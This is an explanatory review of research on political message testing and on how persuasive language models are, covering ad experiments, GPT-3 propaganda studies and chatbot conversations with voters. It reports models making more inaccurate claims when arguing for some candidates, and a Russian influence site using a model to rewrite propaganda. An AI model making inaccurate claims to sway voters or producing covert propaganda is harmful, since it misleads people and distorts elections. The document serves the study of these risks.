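# Language models as political message testers and persuasive drafters

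## What is political message testing, and where do language models come in?

Political message testing means trying out the wording of an advertisement, speech, leaflet or ballot argument on a sample of people before releasing it to everyone else. Candidates, parties, advocacy groups and their consultants all use it. For a long time they relied on small discussion groups and professional judgement. Over roughly the last decade, American campaigns have added randomized experiments, which work on the same principle as drug trials. Language models, the AI programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, could now take over parts of this work, since they can draft a message, argue for it in a typed conversation with a voter, or answer a survey in a voter's place.

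### From draft to release

A campaign team drafting an ad has to decide whether to attack the opponent or praise the candidate, whether the speaker should be a politician or a nurse, and whether to cite a statistic. *Deep data—and big money—are driving a new era in political advertising* (Lempinen, 2024) describes the older way of testing these choices. The team showed the ad to a focus group of 10 or 15 people who resembled the target audience, such as union members or young voters, then adjusted it based on their reactions and the team's own instincts. Focus groups are good at finding phrases that people misunderstand or claims that irritate them, but they can't measure an ad's effect on votes. They have no comparison group of people who didn't see the ad, and 15 people are far too few to detect a shift of a few points.

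A survey experiment supplies the missing comparison. The campaign uploads several versions of its ad to a testing firm, which recruits people online, asks them some background questions and randomly assigns each person to a version. One group sees a placebo instead. In the tests that Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) obtained from the American firm Swayable for *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, the placebo was a public service announcement on a subject such as smoking or texting while driving. Afterwards, everyone answers the same questions, such as how likely they are, from 0 to 10, to vote for a given candidate. Because assignment is random, the groups should otherwise differ only by chance, so the message is the best explanation for any gap in their answers that is too large to attribute to chance.

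Firms now run such tests on thousands of viewers, often within 24 hours, according to Lempinen. The campaign drops the weak versions and buys airtime for the strongest.

### What one test can show

A test estimates the treatment effect, which is the average answer in the group that got the message minus the average answer in the group that did not. Suppose a campaign for a ballot measure recruits 6,000 people and splits them at random into three groups of 2,000. In the placebo group, 1,000 people, or 50%, say they will vote for the measure. In the group that reads message A, 1,080 people, or 54%, say they will. The estimated effect of message A is 4 percentage points (pp).

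A different sample of 4,000 people would have given a slightly different figure. The usual measure of this random variation is the standard error, which for a yes/no question is 100 × √(p₁(1−p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1−p₂)/n₂), where p is the share in favour in each group and n is the number of people in it. Here it is about 1.6 pp. The conventional 95% margin of error is 1.96 times as large, or 3.1 pp, so the data are compatible with a true effect between roughly 0.9 and 7.1 pp, and Message A very probably helps.

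In the last group, which reads message B, 1,100 people, or 55%, support the measure, an effect of 5 pp. B looks one point better than A, but the margin of error on that comparison is again 3.1 pp, so the true difference could be anywhere from about two points in A's favor to four points in B's. The campaign has learned that both messages work, but very little about which one to use.

Adding respondents reduces the margin slowly, because it shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. Cutting it from 3.1 pp to 1 pp takes nearly ten times as many people, about 19,000 per message. Even then, a true gap of one point would exceed the margin only half the time, and an 80% chance of detecting it requires about 39,000 people per message. Analysts can reduce these numbers by adjusting for what they already know about each respondent, such as party and ideology. If this information accounts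 for three quarters of the variation in support, they need only a quarter of the sample, which is still nearly 5,000 people per message for the one-point margin.

### What campaigns have to gain

All this expense makes sense only if messages differ enough to be worth separating. Hewitt and colleagues had unusually good material for finding out. Their archive holds 146 experiments on 617 video ads from 51 Democratic or left-leaning campaigns in 2018 and 2020, with more than 500,000 respondents. It contains every Swayable test that fitted their criteria, so no campaign could keep an embarrassing result out of it. (Four of the eight authors have a financial interest in Swayable; the academics on the team did the analysis under an agreement that let them publish whatever they found.)

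The average ad moved vote choice, measured right after viewing, by 2.3 pp in the 2018 races, 1.2 pp in the 2020 races below the presidency and 0.8 pp in the 2020 presidential race. Sampling error inflates the spread in raw results, so the analysis estimated that error and removed it, leaving a standard deviation between ads of about 1.4, 0.5 and 0.3 pp respectively. These differences are small in absolute terms but large relative to the average effect. Pooling their estimates, Hewitt and colleagues put the ratio of the standard deviation to the average effect at 0.51, so an ad 50% more effective than average is not unusual.

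A typical ad in the archive had only about 350 to 720 viewers, far fewer than the thousands needed in the example above. Such a test can still be useful, because a campaign only needs to choose better than it would by guessing, not prove that its favourite beats the runner-up. If the true effects of ads follow a bell curve with standard deviation τ, and each ad's score carries random error with standard deviation σ, then the top scorer among five ads will on average beat the mean ad by about 1.16 × τ²/√(τ² + σ²). With the 2018 figures and 1,000 viewers per ad answering a yes/no question, σ is about 1.6 pp. Choosing the top scorer then raises the expected effect from 2.3 to 3.4 pp, even though the margin of error on the difference between any two ads is more than 4 pp. With the presidential figures, the same test adds less than 0.1 pp.

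The winning ad's score in such a contest tends to overstate its true effect, because the ad wins partly on quality and partly by luck. In the 2018 example, the winner would score about 4.7 pp on average, well above its true effect of 3.4 pp.

Hewitt and colleagues ran fuller simulations of a Senate campaign. They assumed that an ad cost $15,000 to produce, that each survey respondent cost $2.50 and, based on earlier research, that each net vote took $200 of untested advertising. When ads varied as much as those in the archive, the best plan was to spend 10% to 13% of the media budget on testing. This gained a $1 million campaign 1,581 votes on top of the 5,000 its money would otherwise have bought, and a $5 million campaign 15,197 on top of 25,000. These simulated gains, about 30% and 60%, are smaller than Broockman suggested when he told Lempinen that ads developed this way can "easily double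 the effectiveness" of a campaign's advertising spending. The richer campaign gains disproportionately because it can afford more drafts and bigger samples and then shows the winning ad to more people. Hewitt and colleagues therefore treat testing as something that increases the influence of money in elections.

The weakest part of the argument is the simulations' assumption that every ad's effect shrinks by the same proportion between the survey and television. Hewitt and colleagues know of no test of this assumption, and it could easily be wrong, because the effect of the ad that does best in a survey may fade faster than that of the runner-up. Some evidence suggests the assumption may hold, since ads that did better in one test also tended to do better in a retest six months later, but those were policy ads and the retest was also a survey.

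Campaigns already test their ads, though the question remains unsettled. The firm Swayable tested ads in 6 of the 30 House races that forecasters rated as toss-ups in 2018, and in 20 of 36 in 2022. *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026*, a Swayable marketing document, says the firm's 2025 clients included the "overwhelming majority" of congressional campaigns in battleground districts.

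### Why not just ask an expert?

Hewitt and colleagues looked for a rule of thumb that could pick out the better ad and make experiments unnecessary. Research assistants coded the ads for tone, messenger, emotion, use of facts, production quality and other features that scholars or consultants consider important, and the team checked whether any of them predicted larger effects. In 39 opportunities to find a feature that worked consistently across types of election, they found one. Pushier ads did more for a candidate's favourability in both sets of 2020 races, but this did not hold for vote choice. Ads about issues had an advantage in 2018 but lost it in 2020.

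Experienced people might still sense what a coding scheme misses. To test this, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, first measured the effects of 172 real written messages on 21 issues in a survey experiment with 23,167 participants. The treatment groups read messages on three issues each, and a control group read none. The researchers then asked 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 members of the public to predict the effects. In an example from Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), a group that campaigns to legalize cannabis told readers that 66% of Americans already agreed.

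Both sets of forecasters did barely better than chance, even though 91% of the practitioners said they were directly involved in developing messages. The public overestimated the messages' effects, and once the researchers adjusted for that, the practitioners had no meaningful advantage. Neither years of experience nor expertise in the issue helped.

The experiment yielded 67,215 observations, fewer than 400 per message even with the control group included, so the estimate of each message's effect is rough and the result calls for some caution. Even a forecaster with perfect judgement would often look wrong against these estimates. The noise pulls everyone's raw score towards chance and would shrink a professional advantage, though it would be unlikely to hide a large one. The result fits with what the ad archive showed. Messages differ by amounts that matter to a campaign, and neither theory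 nor experience is a reliable guide to which ones work better. Campaigns therefore have to measure the effects, and doing so with human respondents takes money and time.

### What a language model is

A language model is a program that takes text and calculates the probability of each possible next word or piece of a word. Its developers tune billions of adjustable numbers on an enormous body of writing until it predicts well. To write, the program picks a likely next piece, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The text a user starts with is called the prompt. It may be a short request for 200 words in favour of a ballot measure, or run to many pages and include polling results, earlier drafts and a description of the intended reader.

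At this stage developers have a base model, which does little except continue text. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, as if writing a questionnaire. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers first show the model examples of good answers. They then collect judgements of its own answers, often as ratings or comparisons by people, and adjust the numbers in the model so that the kinds of answers raters preferred become more likely.

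Post-training can change the content of a model's writing as well as its tone. In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) had each model choose between Joe Biden and Donald Trump 100 times. The base version of Mixtral-8×7B picked Biden 47 times, and the post-trained version picked him all 100 times. Llama-3-70B went from 85 to 100, while Qwen1.5-72B chose Biden every time in both versions. A forced choice is an artificial way to question a model, and all three models are now old. Still, the comparison shows how much a model's answers can shift between the base version and the product people use. Potter and colleagues could not say which part of the post-training caused the change.

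People cannot rate every answer that a model produces in training, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to do it. The reward model learns from ratings already collected and gives any new text a score that estimates how people would have rated it. Developers can use those scores to train the first model further or to pick among drafts, for example by generating twenty and keeping the one with the highest score.

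A reward model's score can represent something other than quality. If the model is trained on changes of opinion from survey experiments, it predicts persuasion. Persuading people is different from getting them to like a message, and a campaign that confuses the two may pay for the wrong one. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (LLM stands for large language model) points out that earlier research often finds well-liked messages to be persuasive, but that making people think better of a message does not necessarily change their minds.

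### Three jobs for a model

A language model can write the messages to be tested. In the Senate simulations, each new video ad cost $15,000, which limits how many versions a campaign can test. Text from a model costs almost nothing, so the supply of drafts no longer limits the test. In their overview *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues (2024) judged that the main contribution of models at the time was cheap, fast persuasion at about a human level, and they expected that new models might well change this.

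A language model can also be the other party in a conversation. A leaflet makes the same case to everyone, whereas a canvasser can hear an objection and answer it, but canvassing takes a person's time for every voter reached. A prompted model can hold many such conversations at once, and researchers can use it to compare one-way messages with conversations under controlled conditions. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared generic messages, tailored messages and interactive exchanges in this way.

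The most unusual use of a language model is as the audience. The prompt describes a voter, and the model answers a survey or joins a focus group as that voter might. Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, interviewed Claudio Novelli, a Yale researcher whose team has drawn up rules for parties considering this. Novelli would allow simulated groups for internal brainstorming but not for decisions such as whether to enter an alliance. Simulated groups are attractive because a single one-point comparison can take 38,000 human respondents, or about $95,000 at the price used in the simulations. A campaign could combine a simulated audience with a model that writes, and draft, test and redraft a message thousands of times before any voter saw it. The value of the winning draft would then depend on how closely the simulated answers track real ones.

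## Can a language model write a political message that changes minds?

Language models can write political messages that shift people's views by a few points on a 100-point scale, and they could already do so at the end of 2022. That November and December, Hui Bai and colleagues ran three survey experiments with 4,829 Americans, published in 2025 as *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*. Participants rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100, read one message and rated the policy again. The team preregistered all three experiments by filing its research questions and planned analysis in advance, which makes it hard to search the data afterwards for a comparison that happened to come out well.

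### Three experiments with GPT-3

The first experiment was about a ban on smoking in public places and the second about a ban on assault weapons. In both, each participant read one of four randomly assigned kinds of text. One group read a message by an OpenAI model, either GPT-3 (smoking) or the slightly newer GPT-3.5 (weapons). The model wrote 50 messages for each policy, all from the same plain request for 200 or 250 words that could persuade a reader. A second group read one of 50 messages by lay people, who got the same request and the offer of a $100 bonus for the most persuasive entry. A third group read a model message chosen by other participants, 300 of whom had each looked through five drafts and picked the one they expected to work best. The control group read about something unrelated, such as the history of skiing. A final experiment had only the model and control groups, and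 covered a carbon tax, a child tax credit, paid parental leave and automatic voter registration.

| Effect on support, in points | Model's messages | Lay people's messages | Model's drafts, picked by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking ban (1,203 people) | 3.6 | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| Assault weapons ban (2,016 people) | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Four other policies (1,610 people) | 3.2 | no such group | no such group |

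Every effect in the table is too large to attribute to chance. The model's messages and the lay people's did about equally well. On smoking, the 95% interval for the difference between them runs from 1.6 points in the lay writers' favour to 2.1 points in the model's. On weapons, it runs from 1.7 points in the lay writers' favour to 0.7 points in the model's. These intervals are fairly wide compared with the effects themselves, which are 2 to 4 points, so either side could have a modest advantage that the comparison did not detect.

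An average gain of 3 points mixes people who were won over with people who already agreed and became firmer in their view. In an exploratory analysis of the first two experiments, the model's messages moved strong Democrats about 5 points more than strong Republicans, and the gap for lay people's messages was similar, at about 4. Someone whose support began at 80 also gained about 3 points more from a model's message than someone who began at 20, a pattern that did not appear with lay people's messages. Bai and colleagues left out anyone who started above 95, so supporters had some room to move up.

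In the second experiment, about 94% of the people who read a model's message thought a human had probably written it, the same share as among readers of the lay messages. But on 100-point scales, readers rated the writer of the model's messages about 4 points better informed, 3 points more logical, 7 points less angry and 9 points less given to storytelling than the lay writers. Ratings of warmth, morality, authenticity and creativity did not differ detectably. Consistent with these impressions, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 used longer words and almost never wrote "I", while lay people drew on their own lives. A statistical analysis suggested that the model's messages persuaded people partly by seeming factual and calm, and the lay messages partly by seeming original. However, the analysis rests on correlations between ratings and opinion change, and Bai and colleagues warn against interpreting it causally.

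The picking step is the part of these experiments closest to how a campaign would use a model, since few campaigns would send out a first draft unread. Across both policies, the picked drafts did 0.9 points better than drafts taken at random, with an interval from just below zero to 1.9 (p = 0.052, just above the usual 0.05 threshold). If that gain is real, it would be worth a few minutes' reading. It is also small, as one would expect from the poor forecasts that Broockman and colleagues collected.

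### Does a bigger model write a better message?

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a model's size alone contributes to its persuasiveness. The researchers took 22 openly available models with between 70 million and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and gave them the same post-training on 10,000 examples, to separate the effect of size from that of post-training. They added two commercial models, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, whose developers had not disclosed their size. Each of the 24 models wrote three messages of about 200 words for each of ten positions, such as abolishing the electoral college or making Medicaid recipients work. In April and May 2024, 25,982 American adults read one of these 720 messages, a message by a human researcher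 or nothing, and answered four questions on the issue.

A model of average size moved its readers 5.8 pp towards the position it argued for. Persuasiveness rose by 1.26 pp for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of model size, so a model with ten times as many parameters gained about 2.9 pp. Each further gain of that amount requires another tenfold increase. Qwen1.5-7B, a free model with 7 billion parameters, did not differ significantly in persuasiveness from the two commercial models, which the team assumed to have at least 300 billion. No model was significantly more persuasive than the human messages, although these were a demanding benchmark because all ten had already proved persuasive in earlier research.

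The small models seem to have been less persuasive mostly because they failed at the basic task. The researchers scored each message on whether it was legible, stayed on topic and argued for the right side. This score predicted how persuasive a model was, while length, reading level and the share of moral or emotional words did not. Once the researchers adjusted for the score, model size no longer made a significant difference. The two commercial models already had the maximum score, so further gains could not come from improving it. The analysis was exploratory, and the score could be a proxy for some unmeasured quality, but it gives a plausible reason why persuasiveness levelled off as models grew.

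The forecast for larger models is less certain. The curve that fitted best implies that a model with 30 trillion parameters would beat one with 300 billion by only 1.25 pp. The power law, another common curve, implies a gain of as much as 5 pp, and it predicted the results of left-out models nearly as well (an average error of 1.51 against 1.40). The experiment also tested only the effect of size, in models that nobody had trained to persuade. Later models differ in more than size, and *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that models from 2025 were more persuasive than campaign video ads, though in conversation rather than with a single text.

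In the size experiment, the effects of individual messages had a standard deviation of 3.4 pp after allowing for sampling error, the issue and the model. The standard deviation between models, beyond what size explained, was 1.0 pp. Which draft a campaign sends may therefore matter more than which model wrote it. With a spread of 3.4 pp, a perfect judge choosing the best of five drafts would gain about 4 pp (1.16 × 3.4), whereas the lay pickers in Bai's experiments gained 0.9 pp. A good model's drafts probably vary less, since the 720 messages include rambling ones from tiny models, but there still seems to be much to gain from better testing. Tailoring the text to the reader looked less promising at the time. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found no significant advantage for GPT-4's tailored messages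 over its generic ones.

### Against consultants and propagandists

Campaigns can hire professionals, so comparing a model with lay writers is a weak test. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports a late 2023 experiment that compared GPT-4 with eight American political consultants. Both wrote short messages for and against three claims: that vaccine mandates are a good response to pandemics, that US elections are rigged, and that deportations are a good solution to illegal immigration. The 4,955 participants, split almost evenly between Republicans and Democrats, each read either three messages or none.

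GPT-4 beat the consultants by 3.0 pp when the messages argued for the claims and by 2.4 pp when they argued against them. Nearly all of this advantage came from right-leaning positions. GPT-4 led by 6.3 pp against vaccine mandates, 4.1 pp on elections being rigged and 3.4 pp in favour of deportations. On the opposite positions, the gaps were 1.5, 0.9 and −0.1 pp, none of them significant. All eight consultants were Democrats, and they may have been worse at arguing for what they did not believe. They do not seem to have put less effort into their right-leaning messages, which were as long as their left-leaning ones. Telling GPT-4 to write as a committed Democrat or Republican gave it no significant overall advantage.

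The consultants supplied only 18 messages, three for each position. If messages vary as much as they did in the size experiment, the average of three can easily differ by 2 pp from the same writers' average over many attempts, and a gap of 3 or 4 pp on one issue could be largely chance. Consultants also normally work in teams, over weeks, and often on slogans or speeches. The safest conclusion is that GPT-4 matched these professionals on their own side's arguments, in a format that may not have suited them.

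In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-3's writing with six articles from covert propaganda campaigns that journalists or researchers had traced to Russia or Iran. They gave GPT-3 the main point of each article, along with three unrelated propaganda articles as models of style, and had it write three versions. In December 2021 they asked 8,221 Americans whether they agreed with each article's central claim, for example that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the wall on the Mexican border. Agreement was 24.4% without reading an article, 47.4% after reading the original propaganda, and 43.5% after reading GPT-3's version.

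A little human help closed the gap. Agreement rose to 45.6% when the researchers dropped the two articles, out of 18, that failed to make the intended claim, and to 46.4% when they instead cleaned up the prompt. When they used a better prompt and also picked the best of three outputs, agreement reached 52.7%, above the original. The last figure is inflated because they picked the best output using the same survey answers they then reported.

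These effects are several times larger than those for smoking or gun laws, probably because few Americans had a view on Saudi funding for the wall, so an article stating it as fact met little resistance. The outcomes also differ, since the survey counted how many people accepted a factual claim, while Bai and colleagues measured how much support for a policy changed.

Propagandists have used this method. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied DC Weekly, a website in a Russian influence operation that posed as an American news outlet. Until September 2023, the site copied stories almost word for word from partisan and Russian state media. It then began rewriting them with a language model, which one article inadvertently identified as GPT-3. Its daily output rose to 2.4 times that of the busier of its earlier periods, though other changes at the site may have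 contributed. In a survey experiment, the rewritten articles were about as persuasive as the copied ones.

### What the pooled studies find

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) combined experiments that compared models directly with human persuaders in *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models*. A preprint with the same title and figures is the same study. They screened 112 records and kept seven studies, with 17,422 participants and 12 comparisons. To compare results measured on different scales, they used Hedges' g, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers, with a correction for small samples. The average was 0.02 in the models' favour, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, the average is half a point, and the interval runs from models doing about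 1 point worse than humans to about 2 points better.

The average is near zero, but the results differ widely, and sampling error doesn't explain about 76% of the variation between them. The seven studies include those of Bai and Goldstein, as well as five comparisons from conversations. Some measured policy support, others measured whether a message seemed effective, and one counted how often people followed advice in a quiz. The human persuaders varied just as much, from lay writers to state propagandists, and a model's advantage depends on which of them it is compared with.

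Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the model, the format or the subject explained the differences between studies. None did so significantly on its own. Together they accounted for 82% of the variation, but a formula with six adjustable terms will usually fit 12 data points well even if it is wrong. The formula also ranks GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 as more persuasive than GPT-4, which is another reason to distrust it.

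*AutoSynthesis* (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, 2026) provides a second estimate, using a system of language models that searches for studies, extracts their results and pools them. Given much the same question, the system combined 20 effects from eight studies and estimated a g of 0.14, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.23. Five of the studies were also in the manual analysis. The system also accepted controls other than human-written messages, which makes a positive result easier to get, and it wrongly included a study that measured which messages people preferred.

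Taherinezhad and colleagues count the two estimates as close because they differ by less than 0.20. But 0.20 is 5 points on the 100-point scale above, about as large as the largest effect of any message group in Bai's experiments. Models have a clear advantage in one analysis and no detectable advantage in the other. The manual estimate deserves more weight because it compares like with like. An older meta-analysis by Huang and Wang, summarized in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, supports the manual estimate. Across 121 experiments with AI communicators of many kinds, AI and humans did equally well at changing attitudes and behaviour, but AI did worse at changing people's intentions.

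### What a rating straight after reading measures

All these experiments with single texts measured what people said just after reading. Random assignment makes the results good evidence that the text caused the change in people's answers. They are weaker evidence of how many people changed their minds, which would matter a great deal to a campaign. On a scale from 0 to 100, if 100 readers each move from 40 to 43, the average rises by 3 points and nobody crosses the midpoint. If three readers move from 0 to 100 and the rest don't change, the average also rises by 3 points.

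Readers may also guess what result the researchers want and answer accordingly. Comparing them with the control group does not remove this problem, because the control group sees no argument that would hint at the desired result. Bai and colleagues cite earlier research that found little of this behaviour in online surveys, so it is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

The experimental setting also makes the messages look more persuasive than they would be in a real campaign. Participants were paid to read, and researchers removed many who failed attention checks, whereas a voter can throw a leaflet away or see the other side's reply an hour later. Of the 12 comparisons that Hölbling and colleagues pooled, only one measured what people did, while ten measured attitudes and one measured an intention.

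These problems affect comparisons between a model and a human writer less than they affect estimates of how persuasive each one is, because both sets of readers answered under the same conditions. The comparisons still assume that the effects of both kinds of message fade at the same rate. Bai's readers found more facts in the model's messages and more stories in the lay people's, but nobody surveyed them again a month later to see which kind had the more lasting effect.

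## How persuasive are models in conversation, and why?

In a typed conversation, recent language models move people's policy views by roughly 9 to 13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 6 or 7 points for a short text. When researchers followed up with some participants up to ten months later, a small part of the shift remained. In 2026, models beat every group of human persuaders, including champion debaters, in a series of text-based contests. The reason they win is less clear. Much of the evidence points to the number of factual claims a model can fit into a conversation, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

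### What a conversation adds to a text

The largest sample comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025. They ran three experiments in the UK between December 2024 and May 2025, with 76,977 participants. Some people took part more than once, so there were 42,357 different people.

Each participant got one of 707 political positions, some left-leaning and some right-leaning, on subjects such as housing, immigration and public sector pay. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100, explained their view, talked to one of 19 models and then rated their agreement again. Conversations had to last at least two turns and could last up to ten. Participants weren't paid more for continuing past the second turn, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and took nine minutes. The control group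 had no persuasive conversation.

The models ranged from Qwen1.5-0.5B, with half a billion parameters, to large commercial models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. Each conversation used one of eight prompts, chosen at random. One told the model to present plenty of facts and evidence. Others told it to draw out the person's views before arguing (a technique called deep canvassing), to tell stories, to show that other people agreed, to appeal to the person's own moral values, or to argue in the style of a parliamentary debate. The seventh described all of these strategies and let the model choose, and the eighth told it only to be as persuasive as possible.

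To measure what the exchange adds, the researchers gave some participants a 200-word message by the same model instead. GPT-4o moved people 2.94 pp further in conversation than with the message, and GPT-4.5 moved them 3.60 pp further. Hackenburg and colleagues put these gains at 41% and 52%. (The accepted manuscript gives the effect of GPT-4o's message as 6.1 pp, which would make the first gain 48%. A gain of 41% implies a message effect of about 7.2 pp.)

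Earlier in 2025, Argyle and colleagues found that interactive exchanges were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Their experiments were smaller and could easily have missed a gain of 3 pp, so the newer result is the better guide. But the newer result doesn't show that the back-and-forth itself is responsible. Someone who spends nine minutes with a model reads far more argument than someone who reads 200 words, and the experiments had no static text as long as a typical conversation.

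Larger models were more persuasive. The researchers measured size by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model before any post-training. Each tenfold increase was associated with a gain of 1.59 pp (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13), or 1.83 pp among the open models that the team had post-trained identically. A flexible curve did not fit significantly better than a straight line, so there was no clear sign of the levelling off seen with single messages.

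Among commercial models, which developers post-train differently, size was a poor guide to persuasiveness. The estimated gain was 0.32 percentage points (pp) per tenfold increase, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 pp, slightly more than the 3.19 pp gain that the fitted line predicts for a model with a hundred times the compute of the largest ones tested. A campaign therefore has little reason to choose a model by its size.

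### Votes for candidates

Most people have firmer views about a presidential candidate than about a single policy, so those views are harder to change. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment that Hause Lin and colleagues ran before the 2024 US election and published in *Nature* in December 2025. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers told the model to stay respectful and factual, and to fit its arguments to the person's stated political preferences.

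Support for a candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale after people talked with a model promoting that candidate. The shift was larger among people who initially opposed the candidate, and when the conversation was about policy rather than the candidate's personality. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports a 3.9-point shift among likely Trump voters who talked to the pro-Harris model for about six minutes, and estimates that this is roughly four times the average effect of the advertisements researchers tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections.

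The same method produced bigger shifts elsewhere. On a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, the effects reached double digits, probably because few voters had a settled view. In the 2025 Canadian and Polish national elections, the shift was about 10 points. Unfamiliarity is a less obvious explanation there, since these were also major contests between national figures. In all three countries, the models made more inaccurate claims when arguing for right-leaning candidates than for left-leaning ones.

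Reviewers of an earlier version, which did not yet include Canada and Poland, raised several doubts in the journal's published *Peer Review File*. One noted that a person who moves from 100 to 98 has barely changed their view, and asked how many participants had crossed the midpoint of the scale. Another suspected that people who agree to spend several minutes with a chatbot are unusually open to what it tells them.

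However, the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) noted. Even an explicit warning removes only part of the effect, according to DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*. They had 2,144 Americans talk to GPT-4.1 about an economic misconception that each of them held. When participants first read that the model was biased against their own party, the conversation corrected the misconception 28% less than after a neutral message.

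### Against a campaign video

Lin's work compares models with ads that other researchers had tested on different people in different years. Chen and colleagues tested ads and conversations with models together in one experiment. In August 2025 they recruited 12,988 Americans and assigned some of them to the question of whether illegal immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition. One group watched a 30- to 60-second video of an advocate arguing in favour, another talked to one of four models that argued the same side, and a placebo group watched something unrelated to politics.

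The models raised the share of people who expressed any support for the policy by 20.3 percentage points, while the video raised it by 13.5 points, a gap much too large to be chance. The models' effects ranged from 18.8 points for Grok 4 to 22.4 points for Claude Sonnet 4.

The conversation gave participants much more exposure to persuasion than the video did, with a median of seven turns and 614 words from the model. A campaign that has a voter's attention for one minute can't replace the video with a seven-turn exchange. The video's effect of 13.5 pp is also many times that of the candidate ads in the Swayable archive, which averaged between 0.8 and 2.3 pp. Effects depend so much on the issue and the outcome measure that only comparisons within one experiment are very informative.

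The researchers could not make that comparison directly for the minimum wage because a technical fault replaced the video arguing against a $15 federal minimum with a blank page. They moved the people who saw the blank page into the placebo group and used an estimate from their own earlier experiment, in which a similar video had shifted opinion by 9.7 pp. They then reweighted the earlier participants to match the new sample on ten background characteristics, which lowered the video's estimated effect to 5.9 pp, compared with 13.6 pp for the models.

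Reweighting can't correct for differences between the two samples that the researchers didn't measure, or for changes in opinion between the two dates. The estimate also fell by two fifths even though the samples differed only slightly on average, which is a little worrying. The models would still be ahead of the unadjusted 9.7 pp, so the conclusion probably holds, but the size of the lead is uncertain.

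In a second experiment, run in November 2025 with 6,157 people, Grok 4 and three newer models argued against the view each participant already held. There was no human comparison. Averaged over both issues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved opinion by 18.7 pp, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. All four shifted opponents of a policy towards it more than they shifted supporters away from it. Both policies were Democratic positions, so the models may argue better for that side, or the initial opponents may have been easier to move.

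### Do facts do the persuading?

In the *Science* experiments, the prompt that asked for facts and evidence worked best. It moved people by 10.60 pp, 27% more than the 8.34 pp for a plain instruction to be persuasive. The second-best prompt beat the plain instruction by 1.37 pp. Prompts to use deep canvassing or moral reframing, both studied in earlier research, did worse than the plain instruction, which suggested no strategy. These techniques may still work better for human canvassers than for chatbots.

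To find out why, Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to count the checkable claims in each conversation. Its counts agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 percentage points more persuasion (interval 0.23 to 0.38). The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between all the combinations of model, prompt and training tested. Tailoring the argument to the individual mattered much less, with an effect of under half a percentage point.

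The researchers assigned the prompts at random, so the information prompt must have caused the extra persuasion, but it may not have done so by adding claims. Asking a model for evidence can also make its text longer, more confident or better organized, and the number of claims would rise along with these changes. The figure of 0.30 pp per claim is therefore a correlation across prompts, not the measured effect of adding a claim.

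Lin's team reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They rated the conversations for 27 rhetorical strategies and found that supplying facts was among the strongest predictors of success, while emotional appeals and explicit calls to vote were weaker predictors. Forbidding the model to use facts also made it less persuasive, though Chen and colleagues object that such a ban may simply make the model worse at conversation in general.

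Their own experiments give the best reason for doubt. They used the same information prompt as the *Science* experiments, word for word, and found no overall advantage. On immigration tuition in August, it produced 19.6 pp against 21.0 for a plain prompt, and on the minimum wage 13.9 against 13.3. The averages conceal large differences between models:

| Effect on opinion, pp | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
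|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Grok 4 (August) | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Grok 4 (November) | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The drop for the two GPT models is the most convincing result because it is large and appears in both experiments. The gains for Claude and Grok are small compared with their margins of error, and in August they were under one point. The safer conclusion is that the prompt made the GPT models less persuasive and made little clear difference to the others.

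To look for an explanation, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5 mini read batches of conversations and propose what distinguished the persuasive ones. GPT-5.2 then scored all 4,790 conversations from 1 to 5 on each of the ten resulting strategies. Citing sources, evidence and numbers had practically no relationship with opinion change. Suggesting an action, such as signing a petition or calling a representative, had the strongest relationship, and GPT-5 did this unusually often when given the plain prompt. Arguing directly with the participant was associated with smaller shifts.

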